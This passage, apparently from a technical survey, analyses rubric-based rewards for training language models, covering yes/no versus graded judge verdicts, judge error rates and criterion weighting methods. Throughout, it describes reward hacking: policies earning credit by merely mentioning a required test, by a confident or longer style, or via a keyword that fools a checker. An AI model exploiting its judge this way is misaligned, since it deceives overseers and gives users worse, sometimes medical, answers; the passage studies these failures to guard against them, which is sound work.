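The probes were trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, which may have given them an advantage when GPT-4o scored the results. Yet the larger probe led to a worse policy than the yes/no judge, even though the probe agreed with GPT-4o much more closely on fixed answers. The researchers suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers extreme scores, leaving GRPO little variation to learn from. Graded verdicts can therefore be almost as coarse as yes/no ones. The experiment can't show whether yes/no or graded verdicts are easier to exploit, because the final score uses the same kind of rubric as the training reward.

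*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared yes/no verdicts with four-level scores, using independent measures of quality. In the yes/no version, a language model rewrites each medical checklist into two to five broad requirements, each covering a group of criteria, and the judge answers yes or no for each requirement. The four-level version keeps the same requirements, but the judge scores each from 0 to 3 and a program divides the score by 3. The table gives averages over three runs with the 4-billion-parameter model.

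| Measure | Yes/no | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.8 | 36.3 |
| Coverage, judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0 | 35.1 |
| Appropriateness, judged by Doubao-lite | 75.9 | 78.7 |
| Coverage, judged by Doubao-lite | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Average length in characters | 9,800 | 11,500 |

The number of levels made no clear difference to the scores DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave. The half-point gap in appropriateness is much smaller than the variation between runs, and both policies scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. GPT-5.6-luna also rated the two policies almost equally, at 20.3 and 20.1.

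Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, preferred the four-level policy on both measures in all three runs. That policy may have learned to score well with this family of judges, which would be mild evidence that graded verdicts are easier to exploit. But the policy's answers were also longer, and Doubao-lite favoured the longer answers in two other comparisons in the paper.

The paper's edits to untrained answers show how the two rewards respond to particular changes, in points out of 100.

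| Edit | Yes/no | Four levels |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +3.3 | +1.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | −5.8 | −2.7 |
| Delete the key advice | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Under yes/no verdicts, partly meeting a criterion raised the reward by 2.3 points more than a paraphrase did, compared with only 0.3 points more under four-level verdicts. This fits the worry about near misses. But the yes/no reward also fell about twice as much when an edit made the answer worse, so coarser verdicts seem to have strengthened both good and bad incentives. The differences are small, and each verdict covered a whole group of criteria, so the result may not apply to a list of thirty separate items.

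### Changes that yes/no verdicts hide

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, objects to yes/no verdicts because they make changes in a policy harder to detect. Suppose the policy's failing answers used to meet one part of a two-part criterion by naming the warning signs, but now meet neither part. The yes/no verdicts would stay the same, while verdicts that included "half met" would show the decline.

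Cole proves that if the judge's underlying scores follow a normal distribution, yes/no verdicts can't reveal whether those scores have been stretched around the cut-off, while a third grade can. To test this, Cole fitted this model to a judge's scores on seven criteria in mathematics and seven in science, then simulated a stretch on each criterion. None of the 14 changes affected the yes/no verdicts. With three grades and 1,024 answers, a statistical test detected each change at least 96.5 percent of the time. The judge did use the middle grade, for about 17 percent of its verdicts.

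Cole recommends giving each criterion a reward of 0, 0.5 or 1. The argument is convincing for monitoring but weaker for exploitation, because a change that alters no verdict earns no reward, so training does not directly reinforce it. The model also failed to fit HealthBench, which resembles most rubric training more than mathematics does.

A finer grading scale doesn't solve the problem of a flattering style either. Cole shows that if such a style raises the judge's scores on every criterion in the same proportions as a real improvement would, the two can't be distinguished even with continuous scores.

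### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published experiment seems to have compared yes/no and graded verdicts by training the same policy on each, with the same judge and the same individual criteria, while tracking held-out quality. The four-level variant comes closest, but its judge grades rewritten groups of criteria instead of individual ones.

A direct test would use one judge to score every criterion from 0 to 1. One set of training runs would use these scores unchanged, another would round them to 0, 0.5 or 1, and a third would round them to yes or no, with everything else kept the same. Further runs would vary the cut-off and use rubrics with one, ten and thirty criteria.

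*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a suitable way to track the results. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the policy's answers to prompts unlike those used in training. The researchers record the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, and the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. They also record the reward on the training task, to check that a method that looks safer hasn't just slowed learning. The new experiment would also need comparisons of whole answers without a rubric, to catch faults that the criteria don't cover, and separate labels for each part of a compound criterion, to count near misses.

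For a fair comparison, the training judge should grade every policy's answers on the same unrounded scale. If yes/no verdicts are harder to exploit, then among policies with the same score from the stronger judge, those trained on yes/no verdicts should show a smaller gap between the two judges' scores than those trained on graded verdicts. If near misses are the larger problem, many of the criteria that only the training judge credits should be half met, and a stricter cut-off should reduce their number. If adding up the verdicts undoes the rounding, any advantage of yes/no verdicts should shrink as the rubric gets longer.

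## How judge errors on single criteria combine in the total

A judge can err in both directions on a yes/no criterion. Let $a$ be the chance that it passes an answer that misses the criterion, and $b$ the chance that it fails an answer that meets it. If $t$ is 1 when the answer really meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the average verdict is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid t] = a + (1 - a - b)\,t$$

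Suppose the judge passes an answer that misses a criterion with probability $a$ and fails an answer that meets it with probability $b$. A criterion of weight $w$ then adds $wa$ on average to the reward of an answer that misses it and $w(1-b)$ to the reward of one that meets it. Meeting the criterion therefore raises the average reward by $w(1-a-b)$ instead of $w$. For example, if $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a 10-point criterion adds an average of 2 points for an answer that misses it and 9 for one that meets it, so meeting it raises the reward by 7 points on average.

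GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the unearned reward as long as every answer in the group is equally likely to receive it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers and judges, makes this point about single pass/fail rewards. Subtracting the average does not remove the factor $1-a-b$.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modeled how this factor affects training on a single pass/fail reward. In their model, the policy improves when the factor is positive, drifts when it is zero, and gets worse when it is negative, that is, when the judge passes bad answers more often than good ones. As long as the factor is positive, random errors slow learning without changing where it ends, though on a fixed training budget slower learning leaves a worse policy. They found the same reversal at zero when they corrupted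 the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to write Python.

Each criterion in a rubric has its own such factor, so a judge that makes more errors on some criteria than on others changes their relative weights. The figures in this table are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | $a$ | $b$ | Weight after errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides correctly how urgent the case is | 10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
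| Reminds the patient to drink fluids | 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 5.7 |

The rubric's author valued the decision more, but the policy earns more for learning the reminder.

For criteria that describe faults, a mistaken yes lowers the reward. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, for example, the judge reports whether a pitfall is present, and the answer gets credit if it isn't. A judge that says yes too readily would give too much credit for content and deduct too much for faults. The two biases partly cancel in the total, but both kinds of criterion still have less influence on it.

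### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge wrongly passes 10 percent of unmet criteria and wrongly fails 10 percent of met ones, independently on each of $K$ equally weighted criteria. The standard deviation of one verdict is then 0.3, and that of the total is $0.3/\sqrt{K}$. If half the criteria are unmet and a confident style makes the judge pass an extra tenth of those, the style adds 0.05 to the total, however long the rubric is.

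| Criteria | Random error in the total | Gain from confident style | Random error, in criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

A longer rubric gives a better estimate of the share of criteria an answer meets, but it is worse at detecting a difference on one criterion, because the random error in the number of criteria met grows with the length of the rubric. If one answer meets exactly one criterion more than another, such as the call for an ambulance, it gets the higher total about 72 percent of the time with ten criteria and 63 percent with thirty, counting ties as half. Random errors push in different directions in different groups, so they tend to cancel over many updates. The reward for a confident style does not cancel, because it pushes in the same direction every time.

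Judge errors average out less when criteria have unequal weights. Bhattarai and colleagues show in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) that independent errors average out as if the rubric had $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$ equally weighted criteria, where $w$ is the weight of each criterion. If one criterion has a weight of 10 and nine others have a weight of 1, that number is only 3.3.

Correlated errors reduce it further. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the errors of judge models are neither uniform nor independent. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of $\rho$, then $K$ equal criteria average out errors only as well as

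$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, thirty criteria count as 7.7, and no rubric of any length can count as more than ten.

Adding more judges also helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

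Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also found that different judges tend to make the same errors, using rubric criteria with human labels. They compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may not be real mistakes, since the human raters may have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out.

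Both results concern different judges assessing the same item. The additive reward depends on how one judge's errors correlate across the criteria for one answer, and that correlation could be higher or lower. One reason to expect some correlation is the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of an answer influences the verdicts on several criteria. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch judged one criterion at a time in their main runs. Mahmoud and colleagues had their judges grade the whole rubric in one call. When they graded medical criteria separately, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points, but we can't tell from this whether the remaining errors became less correlated.

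Asking the judge the same question several times exposes its random errors. *RAR^2* (2026) splits the variance of the verdicts on one criterion into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the judge passes a particular answer. Suppose it passes two of four answers. If it would pass the same two every time, all the variance reflects a stable difference between the answers. If it is in effect tossing a coin for each answer, all the variance is noise. A single round of verdicts looks the same in both cases, so *RAR^2* repeats the verdicts and drops criteria that seem to produce mostly noise. This can't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time, because the repeated verdicts still agree.

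### When every criterion has to pass

Small judge errors matter more when an answar must pass every criterion to earn any reward, as in the instruction-following reward used by He and colleagues. Suppose, for illustration, that a rubric has ten criteria and the judge errs independently 5 percent of the time in each direction. A perfect answer passes with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. An answer that misses one criterion passes only if the judge is wrong about that criterion and right about the other nine, which has probability $0.95^9 \times 0.05$, or about 3 percent. With thirty criteria, even a perfect answer would pass only about 21 percent of the time.

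With an additive reward, the same two answers would average 0.95 and 0.86. The table shows the possible results when the judge scores each answer once.

| Reward | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Answer with one miss scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| All-or-nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% |

The all-or-nothing reward wastes many comparisons but rarely reverses one. Switching to the additive reward wastes fewer comparisons at the risk of reversing more. Neither reward is clearly better against random errors, at least for answers this good.

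Now suppose the policy learns to miss one criterion in a way that the judge passes half the time. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the flawed answer's chance of passing rises from 3 to 32 percent, while its additive reward rises only from 0.86 to 0.905. The policy therefore gains more from fooling the judge on the only criterion it misses when every criterion must pass.

### Measured error rates

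Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues tested several candidate judges on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, comparing each verdict with the majority vote of the three frontier models. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Wrong yes, medicine | Wrong yes, science | Wrong no, medicine | Wrong no, science | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
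| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

The paper reports false-positive and false-negative rates as shares of all verdicts, so each judge's three figures for a domain add up to about 100. These rates can't be used directly in the formula, because $a$ is a share of the unmet criteria and $b$ is a share of the met ones.

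On another set of medical prompts, the untrained model met about 30 percent of the criteria by weight. If it also met about 30 percent here, a rough estimate is that GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 15 percent of unmet medical criteria (10.3 divided by 70) and wrongly failed about 23 percent of met ones (6.8 divided by 30). A criterion would then keep about 63 percent of its weight with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, compared with 82 percent with GPT-OSS-120B and 44 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

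Gupta and Joshi cite GPT-4o-mini's figures as evidence that rubric judges err mostly by marking unmet criteria as met. In medicine, most of GPT-4o-mini's errors were of this kind, but its error rate may not have been higher on unmet criteria than on met ones. Most criteria were probably unmet, which gave it more chances to make this error. GPT-4o-mini in science and Qwen3-30B-A3B in both domains do look lenient by both count and rate.

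The errors were much more one-sided on trained policies. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked its verdicts against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Late in ordinary rubric training, GPT-4o-mini overcredited the 8-billion-parameter model on 40.4 percent of the criteria in a medical benchmark and 37.3 percent in a science benchmark. In the paper's breakdown by criterion, undercrediting never exceeded 3.1 percent.

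In science, Claude gave these answers a score of about 50 percent. If they met close to that share of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini passed roughly three-quarters of the criteria they failed to meet, which left each criterion with about a quarter of its intended weight in the total.

On the medical benchmark, the gap between the two judges' scores was already 29 points early in training and grew to 44, so training did not cause all of it. Mahmoud and colleagues also used different prompts and a different reference judge, which may explain part of the difference from their table. An error rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore not apply to another, even before training changes the policy.

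### Why error rates measured before training mislead

In the formula, $a$ is a fixed property of the judge. In practice, $a$ also depends on how answers miss the criterion, which the policy controls. The next table uses invented figures for a criterion that requires an answer to explain when a CT scan is necessary.

| How the answer misses the criterion | Judge passes it | Share of misses before training | Share after training |
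|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions a scan | 4% | 90% | 20% |
| Mentions a scan without explaining when it is needed | 64% | 10% | 80% |

The judge's error rate $a$ is 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.10 before training. After training, it is 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.52, about five times as high, even though the judge model and its instructions are the same.

The reward favors this shift. Suppose the judge passes a full explanation 95 percent of the time. Merely mentioning a scan then raises the chance of credit by 60 percentage points, and giving the full explanation adds only 31 more. The reward $wa$ is no longer a constant that GRPO subtracts, because an answer can increase it by mentioning a scan. The growing share of mistaken new credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak judge fits this account.

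*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) draws the same conclusion for systems in which an answer must pass several checks. It treats the chance of a wrong pass as a property of each answer, and argues that this chance must be measured on errors made by the model that will write the answers. The paper predicts that a judge can catch random errors well and still miss the kind that this model tends to make.

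In *Variation in Verification* (2025), each of 15 models judged answers written by the same 15 models. The judges reliably accepted correct answers, but they caught fewer of the wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. Gupta and Joshi report that, for one judge, the share of wrong answers caught fell from 68 to 17 percent. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are easy to see, and stronger models do so less. Nobody trained these models against the judges, so the result shows only that a judge's error rate depends on which model writes the answers.

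The clearest evidence of how judge errors affect training comes from rewards with a single pass/fail check. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.9 percent it reached with correct rewards. In another experiment, the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", and after training the policy solved 0.6 percent of its arithmetic tasks instead of 85.6 percent. The initial error rate would not have predicted which training run failed.

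If a keyword fools the judge on one of a rubric's thirty criteria, the policy gains only a thirtieth of the reward, so such a collapse seems less likely. A trick that works on many criteria would be more dangerous. To detect either kind of trick, a team needs to measure the judge's errors on the policy's own answers throughout training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend.

### Reward gain

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* extends the idea of a shrunken weight to graded scores. A criterion's reward gain is the judge's average score when answers meet it minus the average when they don't. For yes/no verdicts this is $(1-b) - a$, the same factor as before. On the PointRubric collection, Mistral-7B's yes/no verdicts had an average gain of 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.37. With only four answers per prompt, some of that spread must be due to chance.

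The paper splits the reward difference between two answers exactly into three parts. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gain on criterion $k$, $\bar\Delta$ the average gain, and $S_i$ the number of criteria that answer $i$ really meets. With equal weights,

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(t_{ik} - t_{jk})}_{\text{imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

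The base signal favours the answer that meets more criteria, and the imbalance term favours the answer that meets the criteria with larger gains. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the judge's score for an answer on one criterion and the judge's average score for answers that also meet, or also miss, that criterion.

Suppose three criteria have gains of 2, 2 and 8, which average 4. Answer $i$ meets the two with small gains, answer $j$ meets the one with the large gain, and the residuals are zero. The base signal favours $i$ by 4/3, but the imbalance term is (−2 − 2 − 4)/3 = −8/3. The two terms add up to −4/3, so $j$ scores 4/3 higher than $i$ although it meets fewer criteria.

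The researchers counted how often the judge's raw confidence scores ranked pairs correctly when the imbalance helped the better answer and when it hurt.

| Judge and collection | Imbalance helps | Imbalance hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

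The direction of the gap is expected because the total includes the imbalance term. The size of the gap is more informative, and it is smaller for the better judge. All of these figures treat the answer that meets more criteria as the better one, so they don't show whether the judge ranks answers correctly when one criterion is critical.

### Why equalizing the gains made ranking worse

The researchers used the true labels to give every criterion the same gain, subtracting the average score for unmet answers and dividing by the gain. This removed the imbalance term completely but made the rankings less accurate. The share of PointRubric groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30 percent with Mistral-7B's raw scores to 70.26 percent with the adjusted scores. For Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6, it fell from 36.99 to 21.95 percent.

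Dividing by the gain also rescales the residuals. Suppose the judge's scores are off by about 1 point on two criteria, one with a gain of 10 and the other with a gain of 0.5 (invented figures). After equalizing, the errors are about 0.1 and 2, respectively. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell whether answers meet the criterion, so equalizing amplifies the least reliable verdicts. Raising a criterion's weight to compensate for the judge's errors would have the same drawback.

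The paper's own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it sorts the judge's scores for all answers and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to their own cluster's median. Before averaging, it moves any score below the low median or above the high median to the nearer median.

Suppose the scores are −8, −6, −5, 4, 6 and 15. The clusters are the three negative and the three positive scores, with medians of −6 and 6. The −8 becomes −6, the 15 becomes 6, and the other scores stay the same. A single criterion can then separate two answers by at most 12 points before averaging, however confident the judge is.

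Clipping improved ranking modestly. Across both judges and both collections, it ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups entirely correctly, compared with 961 for the raw scores. Among the pairs for which the researchers could calculate the imbalance, clipping corrected 74 and spoiled 35. The imbalance had hurt 58 of the 74 corrected pairs. Limiting only the high scores worked almost as well, with 1,004 groups correct, so most of the benefit came from lowering the scores for the judges' most confident yes answers.

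The effect on training was larger. Mistral-7B's score on WritingBench rose from 43.32 to 52.24, and clipping accounts for most of that gain. Training on the raw scores gained only 2.51 points, while each of the three runs with clipping gained at least 8.66. WritingBench uses a separate critic model with its own criteria, so this is better evidence than a higher training reward would be, but the researchers didn't check how often the judge wrongly passed criteria for the trained policy's responses. Even with clipping, each such error can add as much reward as a correct pass.

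## Whether weights can protect the criteria that matter

The obvious remedy for compensation is to give the critical criterion more weight. In the chest pain example, answers A and C recommend calling an ambulance and meet four and five of the nine easy criteria, respectively. Answers B and D don't recommend calling one, but they meet eight and seven. The table shows the four answers' rewards when each easy criterion has a weight of 1.

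| Weight of the critical criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

B still scores higher than A when the critical weight is tripled. They tie at a weight of 4, and A scores higher only above that. But tripling the weight does give A and C the same average reward as B and D, so training on this group no longer discourages the call for an ambulance, though it doesn't encourage it either.

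The threshold of 4 holds only for these two answers. For an answer that calls for an ambulance to always beat one that doesn't, even one that meets all nine easy criteria, the critical weight has to be above 9, or more than half the total. The warning signs in RubricHub's car accident rubric have 10 points and would need more than 223 for the same guarantee. Two criteria can't each outweigh everything else in a rubric, but each can outweigh all the easy ones combined.

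The judge's errors raise the threshold further. If they halve the influence of the critical criterion and don't affect the easy ones, the critical criterion needs a weight above 8 for A to score higher on average. A very large weight also makes each wrong verdict on that criterion distort the reward a lot.

### Hidden weight from near-duplicates

The weights written in a rubric don't always match how much each property of an answer affects the score. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several criteria may describe the same property, which then earns credit more than once. In its example, one answer explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours, but a less informative answer scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

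*Rubric Dropout* reprints a RubricHub rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the answer to say that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 and very rare after 7. Another requires a separate section, titled "Upper Age Limit", with the same information. A third requires an explanation of why cases decline after about age 5. Two more require the answer to give the peak age of 2 to 3 years.

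Repetition like this can undo a deliberate weight. When the critical criterion has a weight of 5, A leads B 9 points to 8. If one of the easy criteria that only B meets also appears in two other wordings, B leads 10 to 9. Stating a critical requirement in five ways can also protect it, with the same effect as a weight of 5, as long as the judge gives all five the same verdict.

### Fixed weights

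*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested reweighting directly on its medical rubrics. The researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only these weights:

| Type of criterion | Share of criteria | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 13.5% | Weight multiplied by 3 |
| Duplicate | 11.3% | Weight set to 0 |
| Formatting | 7.2% | Weight set to 0 |
| Needless test | 2.6% | Weight set to −1 |

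The trained model's appropriateness was 25.3 with the new weights and 26.0 with the old ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. Coverage was also about the same. The untrained model's appropriateness was 54.1, so the new weights recovered none of the drop.

But tripling the weights of the critical criteria may not have been enough to stop a policy from making up for missing them. If those criteria started with average weights, tripling raised their share of the positive weight from roughly 14 to 38 percent. The other criteria still had more total weight, and meeting about three of them could offset one missed critical criterion. Reweighting also can't help much if the judge gives credit for critical advice that isn't there. The experiment is good evidence against moderate reweighting, at least with this judge, but a weight large enough to outweigh all the easy criteria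 might still work.

Other comparisons also find that the choice of fixed weights makes little difference. Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models with equal weights and again with weights that GPT-4o predicted. The predicted weights changed the average over six benchmarks by −0.2, +0.6 and +0.9 points. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the weighting and averaging, starting from importance ratings of 1 to 5. No alternative was consistently better, which the paper takes as a sign that the design of the criteria matters more.

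*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compared equal weights, the PointRubric collection's official importance weights, and learned weights. A small network produced the learned weight for each criterion from the judge's scores and the types of criteria in the prompt. The researchers trained the network on labelled answers and tested it on others, with two judges and five ways of transforming the scores. The table gives the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly in four of the ten settings.

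| Judge and score | Equal | Official | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, yes/no | 30.71 | 32.05 | 32.82 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, yes/no | 56.81 | 58.54 | 62.00 |
| Mistral-7B, raw confidence | 75.82 | 75.82 | 76.20 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, raw confidence | 81.57 | 80.81 | 81.38 |

The official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two. The learned weights raised accuracy in nine settings and lowered it by 0.19 points in the other. According to the paper, the official weights had mixed results because a criterion's real influence is its weight times its reward gain, so a weight that reflects only importance can have the wrong effect.

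A simpler explanation is that the correct order in this test ranks answers by how many criteria they meet, so importance weights had to reproduce an order that ignores importance. The official weights did help with yes/no verdicts for both judges, but unequal weights also break ties, and this measure counts ties as errors. The learned weights had an advantage because they were trained on the same kind of order. They also need labelled data, and the researchers warn that they overfit easily. These results don't show whether a heavier weight protects a critical criterion.

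In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained three models to use tools such as web search safely, and compared fixed weights with weights that a language model chose for each task. The weights applied to four dimensions of the rubrics: the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the safety of the final response, and helpfulness.

With the fixed weights, safety scores were 0.1 to 3.0 points higher, and usefulness scores ranged from 1.0 points lower to 0.8 points higher. Programs checked nearly all the criteria in this experiment, so errors by an AI judge had little effect on the result. But critical requirements had a second protection, a penalty on the whole dimension for breaking certain strict rules.

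Removing a kind of behaviour from the reward, by setting its weight to zero, had a much larger effect than changing who chose the exact weights. When Loye and colleagues removed the dimension for response safety, the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 84.1 to 72.1. Removing the dimension for tool inputs raised the safety score by 6.2 points but lowered usefulness by 3.8.

### Weights that change during training

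A fixed weight also doesn't change as the policy learns. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found that 52 to 81 percent of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy, received the same verdict for every answer in a group, so they couldn't separate the answers at that step. Several methods therefore recalculate the weights for each group.

Focal Reward, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, moves weight away from criteria that good answers already satisfy. From the judge's pairwise scores, which run from 0 to 10, a program first calculates an ordinary reward with the base weights $w_k$, then estimates how saturated each criterion is and adjusts its weight:

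$$P_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_i r_i\, \bar{s}_{ik}, \qquad w'_k \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^2$$

Here $\bar{s}_{ik}$ is answer $i$'s average score on criterion $k$ against the other answers in the group. The coefficients $r_i$ add up to 1 and are larger for answers with a higher ordinary reward, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The program rescales the new weights to keep their total the same, then recalculates the reward from the same scores, so the method needs no extra judging.

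The square makes the adjustment strong. If two criteria have equal base weights but saturations of 0.9 and 0.4, the second ends up with about 36 times the weight of the first.

Basing saturation mainly on the highest-scoring answers helps against compensation. In the chest pain group, half the answers meet the critical criterion, but the two highest-scoring ones, B and D, miss it, so its saturation is lower than that half would suggest. Using the paper's settings and yes/no verdicts, and counting every win as a clear one, its saturation is about 0.31, while the easy criteria average 0.74. If all the easy criteria were equally saturated, the critical one would get about seven times the weight of each, enough to put A ahead of B.

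However, the result depends on which easy criteria the answers meet. Suppose C meets A's four and one more, D meets C's five and two more, and B meets D's seven and one more. B then meets one criterion that no other answer meets, and Focal Reward gives that one a large weight too, so B stays narrowly ahead of A and C. The method raises the weight of criteria that the best answers rarely meet, and those criteria may not be important.

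Focal Reward did better than the best fixed sum on average for all three models.

| Model | Best fixed sum | Focal Reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.49 | 45.68 | +2.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.64 | 60.02 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.36 | 68.86 | +2.50 |

The better of Focal Reward's two versions beat the best fixed sum on all six benchmarks, so the gains are fairly consistent. For the largest model, though, more than half of the total gain came from Arena-Hard, and without that benchmark the average gain would be about 1.3 points. Focal Reward also raised scores and pass rates on hard criteria more than the fixed sum did, but a hard criterion isn't necessarily a critical one.

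Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, instead propose POW3R, which separates how important a criterion is in the final answer from how much the policy can learn from it now. Evaluation still uses the human weights, but the training weights shift towards criteria that distinguish between the policy's current answers. They compared POW3R with ordinary rubric training across three starting models and two datasets, measuring the average rubric reward and the share of prompts whose answer meets every required criterion. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

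With the default settings that *Rubric Dropout* used, POW3R multiplies each weight by a factor between 0.67 and 1.5, so the ratio between two criteria's weights can grow by a factor of at most about 2.2. That would not be enough to put A ahead of B if the criteria started with equal weights.

*RuACT* (2026) instead narrows criteria that every answer already meets. A model proposes narrower versions of such a criterion, and the method keeps at most three that some of the current answers meet and others miss. For example, if every answer mentions emergency care, a narrower criterion could require that advice to come first. Splitting a criterion this way does not increase its total weight.

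GDPO changes the weights less directly. *GDPO* (2026) addresses training with several rewards, such as one for the correctness of a tool call and one for its format. GRPO adds the rewards and then standardizes the total, which can erase differences. In a group of two answers, for instance, the better one gets an advantage of +1 whether it wins on one yes/no reward or on two. GDPO standardizes each reward first. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, sets out, the advantage of answer $i$ on reward $k$ is

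$$A_{ik} = \frac{r_{ik} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward. GDPO adds up these advantages and standardizes them again across the whole batch of prompts, so that their size doesn't grow with the number of rewards. In the example, a win on two rewards now counts twice as much as a win on one. In the paper's tool-calling experiment, GDPO improved both correctness and format more than GRPO did.

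If every criterion in a rubric were a separate reward, GDPO would favour different criteria from the other two methods. The table shows how each method would treat a yes/no criterion in a group of eight answers. For simplicity, the Focal Reward column counts all answers equally.

| Answers that meet the criterion | Focal Reward: weight factor | POW3R: variance of the verdicts | GDPO: gap between meeting and missing |
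|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 1.00 | 0 | none |
| 1 of 8 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.0 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none |

POW3R favours criteria that split the group evenly, while GDPO gives those criteria the smallest gap between passing and failing responses. GDPO would increase the effect of a single unusual verdict, including a mistaken one. It also cancels any weight applied before the standardization, because multiplying a reward by 10 also multiplies its standard deviation by 10. A team that wanted to protect a critical criterion would have to apply its weight after standardizing.

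### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* starts from the worry that a fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. A trick that satisfies "well-organized" on one prompt may earn credit on thousands of others, at every step of training. The method therefore leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward each time. If $m_k$ is 1 when criterion $k$ stays in and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

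$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

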